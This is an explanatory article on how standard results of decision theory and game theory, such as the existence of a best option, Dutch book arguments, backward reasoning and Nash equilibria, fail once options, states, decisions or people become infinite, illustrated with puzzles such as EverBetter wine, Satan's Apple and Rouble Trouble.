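# Results about rational agents that hold in finite cases and fail in infinite ones

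## What do the finite results depend on?

Any finite list of numbers has a largest member, but an infinite list may not. The list 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on has none, because each entry is smaller than the next and the limit, 1, is not on the list. Many basic results of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, depend on similarly simple facts about finite sets. They concern an idealised agent, a person or machine with consistent preferences and beliefs. The usual proofs that such an agent always has a best option, or that no bookmaker can guarantee it a loss through bets it willingly accepts, assume finitely many options, possibilities and bets. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have collected cases in which the same statements are false once some set in the problem is infinite.

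### Options, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the vocabulary with the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The options are taking it and leaving it. The states are rain and no rain, ways the world might be that the walker can't control. An option and a state together determine an outcome, such as getting wet. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the walker prefers it. Suppose that staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10, and that the probability of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The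 standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4, against 4 for taking it. So the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The only changes that never alter the advice are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An agent has unbounded utility if, for any finite number, some outcome has a utility above it. Since no such conversion can turn a utility function with a ceiling into one without, whether an agent has unbounded utility depends on its preferences, not on the choice of units.

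One choice dominates another if it does better whatever else is the case. Neither taking an umbrella nor leaving it at home dominates, because taking it is better in rain and leaving it is better in sunshine. "Whatever else" can cover the states of the world, as in this example, or the agent's own other choices, and the two uses lead to different puzzles.

### Where infinity can enter

Textbook decision problems have finitely many options, finitely many states and finite utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) points out that one can drop any of these three assumptions. Someone who owns a bottle of wine that improves forever has infinitely many options, one for each moment they could open it. A gamble on how many tosses it takes for a coin to land heads has infinitely many states, even if the only options are to play or to decline. A single outcome may have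 infinite utility, as salvation does in Pascal's wager, or every outcome may have finite utility with no upper bound across outcomes.

The sequence of decisions can also be endless. Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choice, while an endless sequence allows infinitely many, even though each decision has only two options. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) analyses two kinds of agent separately. One picks a whole pattern at once, which is a single choice from an infinite set. The other makes the decisions one by one and may be unable to control its later choices.

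Finally, the number of people affected may be infinite. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, distinguish a single bearer of infinite value from a collection of bearers, each of finite value, whose total is infinite or undefined. A universe with infinitely many ordinary lives is an example of the second, and so is one endless life if its days are counted as the bearers. The arithmetic is much the same in each case, so *Evaluating the Infinite* can apply one extended theory of summation to gambles, unending streams of utility and infinite worlds.

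Some decision problems involve infinitely many possibilities even though their descriptions don't mention infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* discusses the two-envelope problem, in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. You may be tempted to think that, whatever sum your envelope holds, the other is equally likely to hold double or half. That assumption requires infinitely many possible sums, because double and half of each possible sum must also be possible.

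Infinite sets also differ in size. A set is countable if its members can be listed so that each one appears at some finite position. The whole numbers, including the negatives, are countable (0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on), and so are the fractions. A set is uncountable if every such list leaves some members out. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a line are uncountable. The wine drinker has uncountably many options if they can open the bottle at any instant, but countably many if they can open it only on the hour. There are also uncountably many possible patterns in an endless series of yes-or-no decisions.

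### A finite set has a maximum

If an agent can rank any two options and its rankings contain no cycles, then in any finite set it can find an option that no other beats. It compares two options, keeps the better one, compares that with a third, and so on. With n options, this takes n − 1 comparisons. In an infinite set, the comparisons may never end, and there may be no best option. For example, if the nth option has value n/(n + 1), each option is worse than the next, because n/(n + 1) is less than (n + 1)/(n + 2).

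The list 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has a supremum, or least upper bound, of 1. A supremum is a maximum only if it belongs to the set, and 1 is not in this list. When the supremum is finite, an agent can still find a near-optimal option, meaning one within a chosen small distance of the supremum. For example, the ninety-ninth entry, 99/100, falls short by 0.01. The list 1, 2, 3 and so on has no finite supremum, so no entry is near-optimal in this sense.

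Some infinite sets of options still have a best option, and two standard conditions, compactness and continuity, together guarantee one. The set of options is compact if every infinite sequence of options has a subsequence that converges to an option in the set. Value is continuous if, whenever options converge to a limit option, their values converge to the value of that limit. There is always a sequence of options whose values approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence of it converges to an option in the set, and by continuity that option's value equals the supremum, so it is a best option.

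Neither compactness nor continuity alone guarantees a best option. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, each worth the number itself, so that 1 is best. If 1 is removed, the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approaches a number that is no longer an option, so the set is not compact and has no best option. If 1 is put back but is worth 0, the set is compact again, but value jumps at the limit and there is still no best option. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2013), call this kind of jump "discontinuity at infinity", in which ever better choices approach a limit choice that is worth much less than the value they approach. In the wine example, opening the bottle later is always better, but the limit of opening it ever later is never opening it.

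Some results that do not seem to be about maxima depend on a maximum existing. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of dressing for a party. Suppose that your green trousers go better than any others with every combination of the remaining clothes. With three pairs of trousers, four shirts and two pairs of shoes there are 24 outfits, so at least one is best. An outfit without the green trousers cannot be best, because swapping them in would improve it. Every best outfit therefore includes them, so you must wear them. This argument needs a best outfit to exist, so it fails if there are infinitely many outfits and none is best.

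### Regrouping a finite sum does not change it

Expected utility and the total welfare of a population are both sums. Changing the order or bracketing of the terms never changes a finite sum, but it can change an infinite one. For example, (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … equals 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … equals 1.

The standard account of betting leans heavily on this freedom. Write a package of bets as a grid, with a row for each bet and a column for each state, and put in each cell the payoff multiplied by the probability of that state. Adding along a row gives the expected value of one bet. Adding down a column gives what the whole package pays in one state, times that state's probability. In a finite grid both routes reach the same grand total. If every row comes out positive, then the grand total is positive, and so at least one column must be positive as well. A finite package of favourable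 bets therefore cannot lose money in every state. (A set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent and together guarantee a loss is a Dutch book.)

In an infinite grid of numbers, the row totals and the column totals can add up to different sums. Arntzenius and colleagues describe an endless line of friends numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each friend n hands $n to friend n − 1. Friend 7, for example, pays $7 and receives $8. Everyone ends up $1 richer, even though each handover only moves money from one friend to another. If the line stops at friend 100, the gains and losses cancel, because friends 0 to 99 gain $1 each and friend 100, who receives nothing, loses $100.

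Reordering an infinite sum can change its total even when the terms shrink towards zero. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.693, but the same terms taken one positive and then two negative (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) add up to half as much. By a theorem of Bernhard Riemann, these terms can be ordered to give any total. The only convergent sums whose totals don't depend on order are those that would still be finite if every minus sign became a plus. This is one reason why it matters so much whether utility is bounded. If every utility is between −100 and 100, and the probabilities of the states add up to 1, then the weighted utilities, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 100, so expected utility is the same in every order, as with a finite sum. Without a bound, this isn't guaranteed.

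Finite additivity requires that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events be the sum of their probabilities; countable additivity requires the same for an infinite sequence of disjoint events. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used a lottery that satisfies the first rule but not the second, with one ticket for every natural number and an equal chance for each. If each ticket has probability 0, the probabilities add up to 0, although some ticket is certain to win. If each has probability 0.001, the probabilities of the first 1,001 tickets add up to more than 1. Countable additivity thus rules out equal chances, though it permits unequal ones such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Finite additivity alone permits equal chances, with 0 for each ticket and 1 for all of them together. The usual theory doesn't require additivity for uncountable collections of events, so a dart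 thrown at a board can have probability 0 of hitting any given point even though it hits one.

Learning also involves a sum. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Trust in Bayes* (2008), someone tosses a coin, then rolls a four-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails. The chance of rolling a 1 is 0.25 after heads and 0.1 after tails, so before the toss it must lie between those values, and for a fair coin it is 0.175. Heads and tails form a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. A probability is conglomerable in a partition if it stays within the range of its values conditional on the partition's members. For a finite partition, this follows from dividing the event into parts, one for each member, and adding up their probabilities. For an infinite partition, adding them up requires a further assumption.

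### Backward reasoning has a last step

A planner with a finite number of decisions ahead can settle the last one first, since nothing comes after it, then use that answer to settle the one before, and so on back to the first. If the decisions continue forever, there is no last one, so this method can't start.

*Trust in Bayes* illustrates the difference with a series of swaps. An agent holds 50 cents on day one and can exchange it for 75 cents on day two, that for 87.5 cents on day three, and so on, with 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars available on day n. If day three is the last, the agent will take the 87.5 cents then, so it should swap on day two, and therefore on day one as well. If there is no last day, every swap still offers a gain, but an agent that always swaps never collects anything. The problem comes from the unlimited number of days, not the size of the prizes, since the sums never reach a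 dollar.

### The results and the facts behind them

Some results draw on more than one of these facts. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does after every possible history. An agent with finitely many steps, and finitely many possible actions and observations at each, has finitely many policies, so one of them is best. The agent can find it by working back from the final step. An agent with an unlimited lifetime can have infinitely many policies, so there may be no best one, and it has no final step to work back from.

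| Result in the finite case | Where infinity enters | Finite fact that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some option is at least as good as every other | Options | A set has a maximum |
| Choices that are each right are right together | Sequence of decisions | A set (of whole patterns) has a maximum; for choices made one by one, also a last step |
| Bets that are each favourable cannot add up to a sure loss | Sequence of decisions, one for each bet; states | Regrouping leaves a sum unchanged |
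| Every option has a definite, finite expected utility | States, together with the size of the values | A sum has one finite total, whatever its order |
| An option that does better in every state has the higher expected utility | States, together with the size of the values | Sums stay finite, so one can compare them term by term |
| Present credence equals the expectation of future credence (the Reflection Principle) | States, through an infinite partition | Regrouping leaves a sum unchanged |
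| Total welfare ranks any two populations | Number of people | A sum has one finite total, whatever its order |
| A learning agent has an optimal policy | Options (policies); sequence of decisions | A set has a maximum; backward reasoning has a last step |
| An agent can vet a line of successors by starting from the final one | Sequence of decisions, spread over many agents | Backward reasoning has a last step |

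## Must there be a best option?

An agent choosing among finitely many options always finds a best one if it can compare any two and its preferences contain no cycle, because it has only finitely many comparisons to make. In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath credits this result to the economist Amartya Sen and infers that if a finite set has no best option, the agent either cannot compare some of the options or has a cycle in its preferences. An infinite set may have no best option even if the agent can compare any two options and has no cycle.

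### Three cases with no best option

Wine normally improves for a while and then spoils, so there is a best time to open it, even for a drinker who could wait any length of time. The philosopher John Pollock described a wine that improves forever, which he called EverBetter wine, in *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. If the drinker is immortal and doesn't mind waiting, it is always better to open the bottle later, so there is no best time to open it.

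Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar choice, in which God offers to let you live for any finite time you name. Suppose a life of n years has utility 100n/(n + 100), so that a longer life is always better. Then 100 years are worth 50, 900 years are worth 90, and 9,900 years are worth 99. No lifespan reaches the supremum of 100, but someone who asks for 9,900 years knows that no other request would have added as much as 1. Their shortfall from the supremum is a hundredth of the range from 0 to 100, and that fraction is the same whatever units one uses for utility.

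The problem is worse if value is unbounded. Suppose each year adds 1 unit of value, so that n years are worth n. Someone who asks for 9,900 years could have had a million more just by asking. For any request and any amount, some other request is better by more than that amount. The shortfall also can't be a small fraction of the range of possible values, because that range is infinite.

Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, finds the same difficulty in altruism. A charitable trust can help more people the longer its money grows, but only if it eventually spends the money. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives figures for a fund that starts with $100 million and earns 3% a year after inflation, where each $100 spares one person the symptoms of a disease for a year. Spending the money now helps 1,000,000 people. Spending it after one year could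 help 1,030,000, and after a little less than fifty years, 4 million. If the growth never stops and there are always enough patients, a later closing date always helps more people, but a trust that never closes helps nobody.

*The philanthropist's paradox*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers two ways such a fund could have a best closing date. First, the fund may eventually be able to pay for everything that needs doing. If 400 million people needed the treatment and its price stayed the same, the fund could treat them all after about 203 years, and waiting longer would help no one else. This fails if the cost of solving the world's problems grows faster than the fund. Second, the universe may end, so there would be a last date on which anyone is left to help.

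A donor who gives less weight to later benefits may also have a best date. If benefits lose 2% of their value with each year of delay, waiting a year still multiplies the value of the gift by 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094. If they lose 4%, waiting multiplies it by 0.9888, and the donor should give at once. The essay treats this kind of discounting as implausible, since a person's happiness seems to matter equally whenever it occurs.

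Satan's Apple, a puzzle about taking as many pieces as one safely can from an apple cut into infinitely many, also has no best choice. For similar reasons, some idealised learning agents have no optimal policy.

### Conditions that guarantee a best option

The extreme value theorem guarantees a best option when the set of options is compact and value is continuous. On the number line, a set is compact if it lies between two finite bounds and contains all its limits. The lifespans from 0 to 1,000 years, both ends included, form a compact set, so one of them is best if value varies continuously with length. The theorem doesn't cover the set of lifespans below 1,000 years, which leaves out the limit of 1,000, or the set of all finite lifespans, which has no upper bound.

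Adding an endless life as the limit of ever longer ones makes the set of finite lifespans compact. In the bounded example, giving the endless life a utility of 100 makes value continuous and the endless life the best option. If every year adds 1, no finite utility for the endless life achieves this, because some finite life is always worth more. Adding the limit doesn't help the wine drinker or the trustees either, because value is discontinuous at infinity in their cases.

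A best option can exist even where the theorem's conditions fail. Ordinary wine has a best drinking date because its quality peaks, even though the possible dates have no upper bound. A jump in value doesn't always rule out a best option either. If an endless life were worth 150, value would jump upwards at the limit, and the endless life would still be best.

### What should the agent choose?

Suppose you must name your lifespan once and for all, and no choice is best. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that the question "What should I do?" then has no single answer. If utility is bounded, they suggest the vague guideline of picking a very large number, which brings your utility close to the supremum. If it is unbounded, they would only rank the requests, without judging which is rational, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one, and one is better than none. This ranking is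 a sensible way to compare any two requests, but it doesn't settle where to stop or whether someone who asks for 80 years has done anything wrong.

They also ask what could cause you to name one lifespan rather than another, and compare your choice to that of Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two equally attractive bales of hay. A real donkey would go to one of them rather than starve, which shows how an agent can act without a decisive reason for its particular choice. But the donkey loses nothing by picking arbitrarily, whereas you give up a longer life whatever number you pick.

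Another answer is satisficing, or accepting any option that is good enough. If 80 years counts as good enough, you may ask for 80 years or any longer time. Jitendranath distinguishes the economist Herbert Simon's version, a rule of thumb that saves limited reasoning power, from that of the philosopher Michael Slote, who argued that satisficing can be rational even when there is no need to save it. The first version of Vallentyne and Rubio's *Infinity in ethics*, which Vallentyne wrote alone in 2001, concludes that where no option is best, morality can demand only that we almost maximise or, more weakly, that we satisfice.

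It is hard to say how to set the threshold. One could define it by distance from the supremum. In the bounded example, a tolerance of 1 permits any request for 9,900 years or more, but the unbounded example has no finite supremum. In *Option Ranges*, Chappell raises a related objection to moral theories that require consequences acceptably close to the best: nobody can apply such a rule without knowing what the best is.

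An absolute threshold avoids that objection, but Jitendranath sees no way to set one that isn't arbitrary. Simon's reason for stopping early doesn't apply to the lifespan choice, since asking for 800 years takes no more thought than asking for 80. Your plans might suggest a figure, such as the time you need to raise children or finish a book, but they give you no reason to refuse further years if those are worth as much as the earlier ones.

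Satisficing has a further problem when an agent can postpone its choice. In Vallentyne and Rubio's example, also from the 2001 version, an agent can produce one unit of value now or wait. If it waits, it can produce two units at the next step, three at the one after, and so on. Suppose 10 units are enough. At the tenth step the agent may stop and produce them, but it may also wait, because even more will be available later. The same is true at every later step, so the agent can satisfy the rule forever and produce nothing. The proposed repair is to judge whole strategies, which permits "stop at step 10" but rules out "always wait". The drawback is that an act's permissibility then depends on the strategy behind it, and no longer directly on the act's own consequences.

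A stricter view is that every choice is irrational. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, derives this from the rule that an act is permissible only if it maximises expected utility. If you can choose any natural number and receive that much utility, no act maximises expected utility, so no act is permissible. If you are choosing how long to live, the rule forbids a billion years just as it forbids a single day. Meacham presents this as a difficulty for the rule. It is poor advice, since you must choose something and no choice can satisfy the rule.

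*The Number Choosing Game*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes instead that perfect rationality doesn't exist, at least in some hypothetical situations. In the game, you name any finite number and receive that much utility. The essay counts an agent that names x + 1 as more rational than an otherwise identical agent that names x, so for every agent there is a more rational one, and none is perfectly rational. When a reader attributed this result to unbounded utility, the author offered a version in which you may name any number below 100. Every choice can still be improved on, as 99.9 improves on 99. The essay assumes that speaking a long number doesn't reduce your utility, and concedes that in the real universe an agent with a finite lifetime would have a best trade-off between the size of the number and the time it takes to say it.

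One commenter compared the game to linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under constraints. A linear programming problem can have an optimum, no solution that meets the constraints, or no upper limit on the quantity. On this view, "no upper limit" is the correct solution to the game, and an agent that reports it has reasoned perfectly. The author replied that the agent must still name a number.

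*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a sequel, considers whether an agent could be perfectly rational if it picked an arbitrary stopping point. An agent that stopped at 999 would then qualify, although choosing 999 over a million would be an obvious mistake if those were the only two options. One reply is that the choice between two numbers has a best option, while the game has none. The disagreement is about whether it is always a fault to pass up something better, even when every option involves doing so. If it is, any lifespan you request will be faulty. If it isn't, you can be fully rational in asking for 9,900 years, but it is hard to explain why asking for one year would be less than rational.

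Pollock later concluded, in *Against Optimality*, that optimality is the wrong standard for real agents as well. The paper describes an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is slightly better than delivering it to office 2. Delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than either, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Since one can almost always improve on a plan by adding steps that serve some other goal, Pollock recommends adopting good plans and improving them as better ones turn up. This advice depends on being able to revise a plan, so it doesn't help someone who has to name a lifespan once.

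### A creator with no best world

Philosophers of religion have long argued about a creator in the same position. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held in the *Theodicy* (1710) that God would not have created any world unless one was best, because God never acts without a sufficient reason. Others think there is no best world, because a creator could improve any world, for example by adding one more happy creature.

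In *Can God Be Free?* (2004), William Rowe used this possibility to argue against the existence of God. His principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being. If every world has a better alternative, the principle applies to any such creator, so none can be unsurpassably good.

Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder had rejected this kind of reasoning in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994). They imagined a creator that rules out the unacceptable worlds and lets a randomising device choose among the rest. A second creator using the same device might get a better world, but only by luck, so that creator would not be morally better. Rowe answered that a creator with a higher standard of acceptability would be better. Standards can also rise without end, so the proposal faces the same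 threshold problem as satisficing.

If there is one acceptable world for each natural number, countable additivity prevents the device from giving them all equal chances, as it does in de Finetti's lottery. The creator must therefore favour some worlds over others, and could always have shifted the chances towards better ones. Someone who chooses a lifespan at random has the same problem, but a human being can respond by admitting to being less than perfectly rational, which is not possible for the being Rowe targets, since it is perfect by definition.

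### Games without an equilibrium

In a game, the best choice for one player may depend on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many strategies for each has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players are in equilibrium when both choose each move with probability 1/3.

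The statistician Abraham Wald showed that an infinite game may have no equilibrium. Two players each name a non-negative integer. Whoever names the larger number wins 1 from the other, and equal numbers are a draw. If the highest number allowed is 100, both players should name 100. Without a cap, any number loses to the next one up, so no pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium.

Randomising doesn't help. Suppose that your opponent names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If you name 11, you win with probability 1,023/1,024 and lose with probability 1/2,048, so your expected payoff is about 0.9985. A larger number does even better. The same method works against any randomised strategy, because its probabilities add up to 1, so the chance that it names a number above n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. In an equilibrium, each player's expected payoff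 would therefore have to be at least 0.99, at least 0.999 and so on. That is impossible, because one player's gain is the other's loss and their expected payoffs must add up to 0.

This argument relies on countable additivity. A zero-sum game has a value if there is an average payoff that one player can guarantee, or come as close as they like to guaranteeing, and that the other can stop them from exceeding. *Zero-sum games with charges* (2016) recounts that John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a value when each player has finitely many actions, and that Wald showed in 1945 that infinite games may not. *Solution of Wald’s Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011) notes that the larger-integer game has a value if players may randomise with probabilities that are only finitely additive.

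The repair creates a new problem, because each player can now use a strategy under which every finite set of integers has probability 0. If both do so, your expected payoff depends on the order of calculation. If you hold your opponent's number fixed and average over your own, yours is larger with probability 1, so you expect to win 1. If you average over your opponent's number first, the same reasoning implies that you expect to lose 1. The game therefore needs an extra rule for choosing the order, and that rule determines who wins.

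Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that games with finitely many players have an equilibrium in randomised strategies if every player's strategy set is compact and the payoffs are continuous. The set of integers isn't compact, since it has no upper bound. Compactness isn't enough without continuity. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, each player picks a number from 0 to 1, and the payoffs jump at certain combinations. One player can secure an average of 1/3 but no more, while the other cannot hold that player's average below 3/7, so the game has no value. Every version with finitely many choices has a value. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* finds discrepancies between these finite versions and the original, and advises great care in using finite games to analyse infinite ones.

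## Can choices that are each right add up to a disaster?

An agent with no best option can still choose something good, such as a very long life. But if the choice consists of infinitely many smaller choices, making each one correctly can leave the agent very badly off. Arntzenius and colleagues show this with a puzzle about an apple, and other philosophers dispute what it implies for the theory of rational choice.

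### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lets Eve take any she likes. She will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but not if she takes finitely many. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as she can. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, supposes that piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth and so on. Each piece is worth its fraction of the apple, and expulsion subtracts 10. Taking nothing is then worth 0, taking the first ten pieces is worth 1,023/1,024, and taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

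Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and she still stays in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, and adding piece 1 still gives her more apple. So taking piece 1 dominates refusing it, because it is better by 1/2 whatever she does with the rest. Taking piece 2 is likewise better by 1/4, and the same argument works for every piece. Eve takes them all and ends up with −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. She could do worse only by taking infinitely many pieces and still leaving some. The even-numbered pieces, for instance, make up a third of the apple, so taking only those is worth about −9.67.

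### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose that Eve must choose all her pieces at a single moment. No selection is best, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece and any infinite one by taking nothing instead. The argument about the party guest's green trousers seems to apply to Eve too, but it fails because it assumes that a best selection exists. She can improve any selection that lacks piece 1 by adding it, so every best selection includes piece 1. This is true only because there are no best selections, so it doesn't follow that Eve should take piece 1.

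The puzzle doesn't arise when the apple has finitely many pieces. If there are three pieces and Eve is expelled for taking all three, whether she should take the third depends on her other choices, because she loses the Garden if she also takes the other two. With infinitely many pieces, no single piece can make this difference, because adding one piece to a finite selection never makes it infinite.

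Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require an agent to choose its dominant options. Here an option is dominant if it is better whatever the agent's other choices are, rather than whatever the state of the world is. Eve should look at whole selections and pick one whose outcome she likes, such as the first million pieces. With Meacham's numbers the supremum is 1, and even the first ten pieces fall short of it by less than 0.001.

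### Choosing one piece at a time

Now suppose Satan offers the pieces one at a time. In Meacham's version, he offers the first after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every piece by the end of the second minute. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, commit now to a course of action she cannot later revise. It also depends on whether she thinks her choice about one piece will influence her later choices.

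If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the first offer to taking only the first million pieces. Her options are then much the same as when she chose all the pieces at once, with no best plan but many very good ones.

If Eve can't bind herself but her present choice influences later ones, she should take that influence into account. If she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it, since 0 is better than −9. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that the influence must be extremely reliable. Suppose that, after refusing piece 1, Eve still has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece. Because the offers never run out, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. Binding that could fail independently at each offer would be useless for the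 same reason.

In the third case, Eve is sure at every offer that her choice won't influence any later one. She can then treat her later choices as fixed, and whatever they are, taking the present piece is better. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality therefore requires her to take every piece and so be expelled. Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because when the next piece arrives she is free to break her resolution and expects to gain by doing so.

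To make this conclusion easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, one for each piece, who sit in separate cubicles and all decide at the same time. Each cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 knows that nothing decided in one cubicle can affect the decisions in the others, so recommending piece 37 can only help her. The same is true of every other adviser, so they recommend every piece and Eve loses the Garden, although nobody has made a mistake. The comparison is convincing if Eve's successive choices are as separate as the advisers' choices. It is less clear that a person who remembers her plans and cares about keeping them could be sure of this.

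The advisers' reasoning follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcome one would expect on learning that one had performed it. If adviser 37 thinks that the others reason in a similar way, refusing piece 37 is evidence that they will refuse theirs, and even very weak evidence would be enough. Piece 37 is worth 1/2³⁷, or about seven trillionths. If refusing it moves one trillionth of probability from "all the others take their pieces" to "all the others refuse", the expected gain is nine trillionths, so evidential decision theory favours refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, reject this reason because the refusal wouldn't cause anyone else to refuse.

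The two theories may also disagree about what Eve herself should do. Bales holds in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* that, on a natural reading of the puzzle, evidential decision theory does not recommend that Eve take every piece, since taking one is strong evidence that she will take others. Meacham gets the opposite result by stipulating that Eve does not treat any choice as evidence about the others.

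Arntzenius and colleagues argue against the view that each of Eve's choices is rational but the whole sequence is not. They say that people make decisions one at a time, so a separate rule about sequences would not motivate them at any particular decision. They discuss Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he happens to say "0" every time. They would criticise Fred only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but did not.

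This fits the view that all basic requirements of rationality concern how an agent should be at a single time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls this view time-slice rationality and finds compelling reasons for and against it. If you trade a banana for an apple, then trade back and end up worse off, something seems to have gone wrong, even though you may not have broken any rule at either moment.

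### Days in Hell and burned roubles

In two related puzzles, an agent called Donald also accepts one attractive offer after another and ends up badly off. In the first, Trumped, Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, after which he will return to Purgatory forever. As Donald leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and does the same every evening after that. If a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0, stopping after n deals is worth 2n − n = n. One more deal therefore always seems worth accepting, so Donald accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

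In Rouble Trouble, Donald pays a bank a million dollars for a series of offers. At 12:00 it gives him ten numbered rouble notes on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered note he holds. It repeats the offer with ten new notes at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, infinitely often before 1:00. Donald gains nine notes each time, so he has 900 after a hundred offers. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned note 1 after the first offer, note 2 after the second, and so on for every note.

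Donald's mistake, which Eve avoids, is to evaluate each offer without asking which later ones he will accept. Eve considers every possible pattern of later choices and finds that taking the piece is better in all of them. The first rouble offer doesn't pass that test, because if Donald is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he will end up with nothing whether or not he accepts the first. Arntzenius and colleagues think that Trumped leaves out details Donald would need, such as whether God will come back with another offer if he refuses one.

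An agent who doesn't know how many offers will come has more of an excuse. *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (Barrett and Arntzenius), the origin of Rouble Trouble, describes such an agent. *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (Garcia-Fronti, 2008) gives a simpler version, in which a bank has an infinite stack of numbered dollar bills. At each exchange, the agent can either take the top bill or take the top three and return the lowest-numbered bill it holds to the bank. After n exchanges, the first policy has earned n dollars and the second 2n. After infinitely many, an agent that always took one bill has the whole stack, while an agent that always took three has returned every bill and has nothing. It took bill 100, for instance, in the 34th exchange and returned it in the 100th.

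*Deciding and time* (2014) considers a similar lack of foresight in Edward Gracely's puzzle, the Devil's Offer. The agent can enter a lottery for eternal bliss or eternal torment. The chance of bliss rises the longer the agent waits, so it seems to have a reason to wait forever, which is the worst outcome. The paper argues that the analysis of Satan's Apple can be adapted to this case. It also adds a version in which the agent doesn't know it faces infinitely many choices, and argues that even then the paradox is only apparent.

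Some critics have denied that the puzzle about the bills makes sense. As Garcia-Fronti recounts, Myron Pulier objected that the infinite sum of gains is not well defined, and Mark Machina objected that the rules don't determine what the agent holds at the end. According to the abstracts on PhilArchive, Machina produced similar paradoxes with constant wealth and even with no decisions at all, which suggests that the trouble comes from fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. In *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002), Barrett and Arntzenius replied that both critics had misunderstood the puzzle, which depends on where each bill ends up rather than on a sum, and that we can follow every bill from the bank to the agent and back.

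That reply assumes that a bill stays where someone last put it, which the rules for the exchanges don't strictly imply. Satan's Apple avoids this difficulty because its rules specify the consequence of every possible selection. In the version with advisers, everyone decides at once, so nobody performs an endless series of acts.

### Is the inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent who cannot bind itself is not thereby irrational, only open to exploitation in certain situations. Meacham generalizes this idea as the Binding Principle. If a theory of choice has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. Binding here means having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a whole course of action. Willpower alone would not be enough, since an Eve who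 always carried out her plans, but planned as causal decision theory recommends, would still take every piece.

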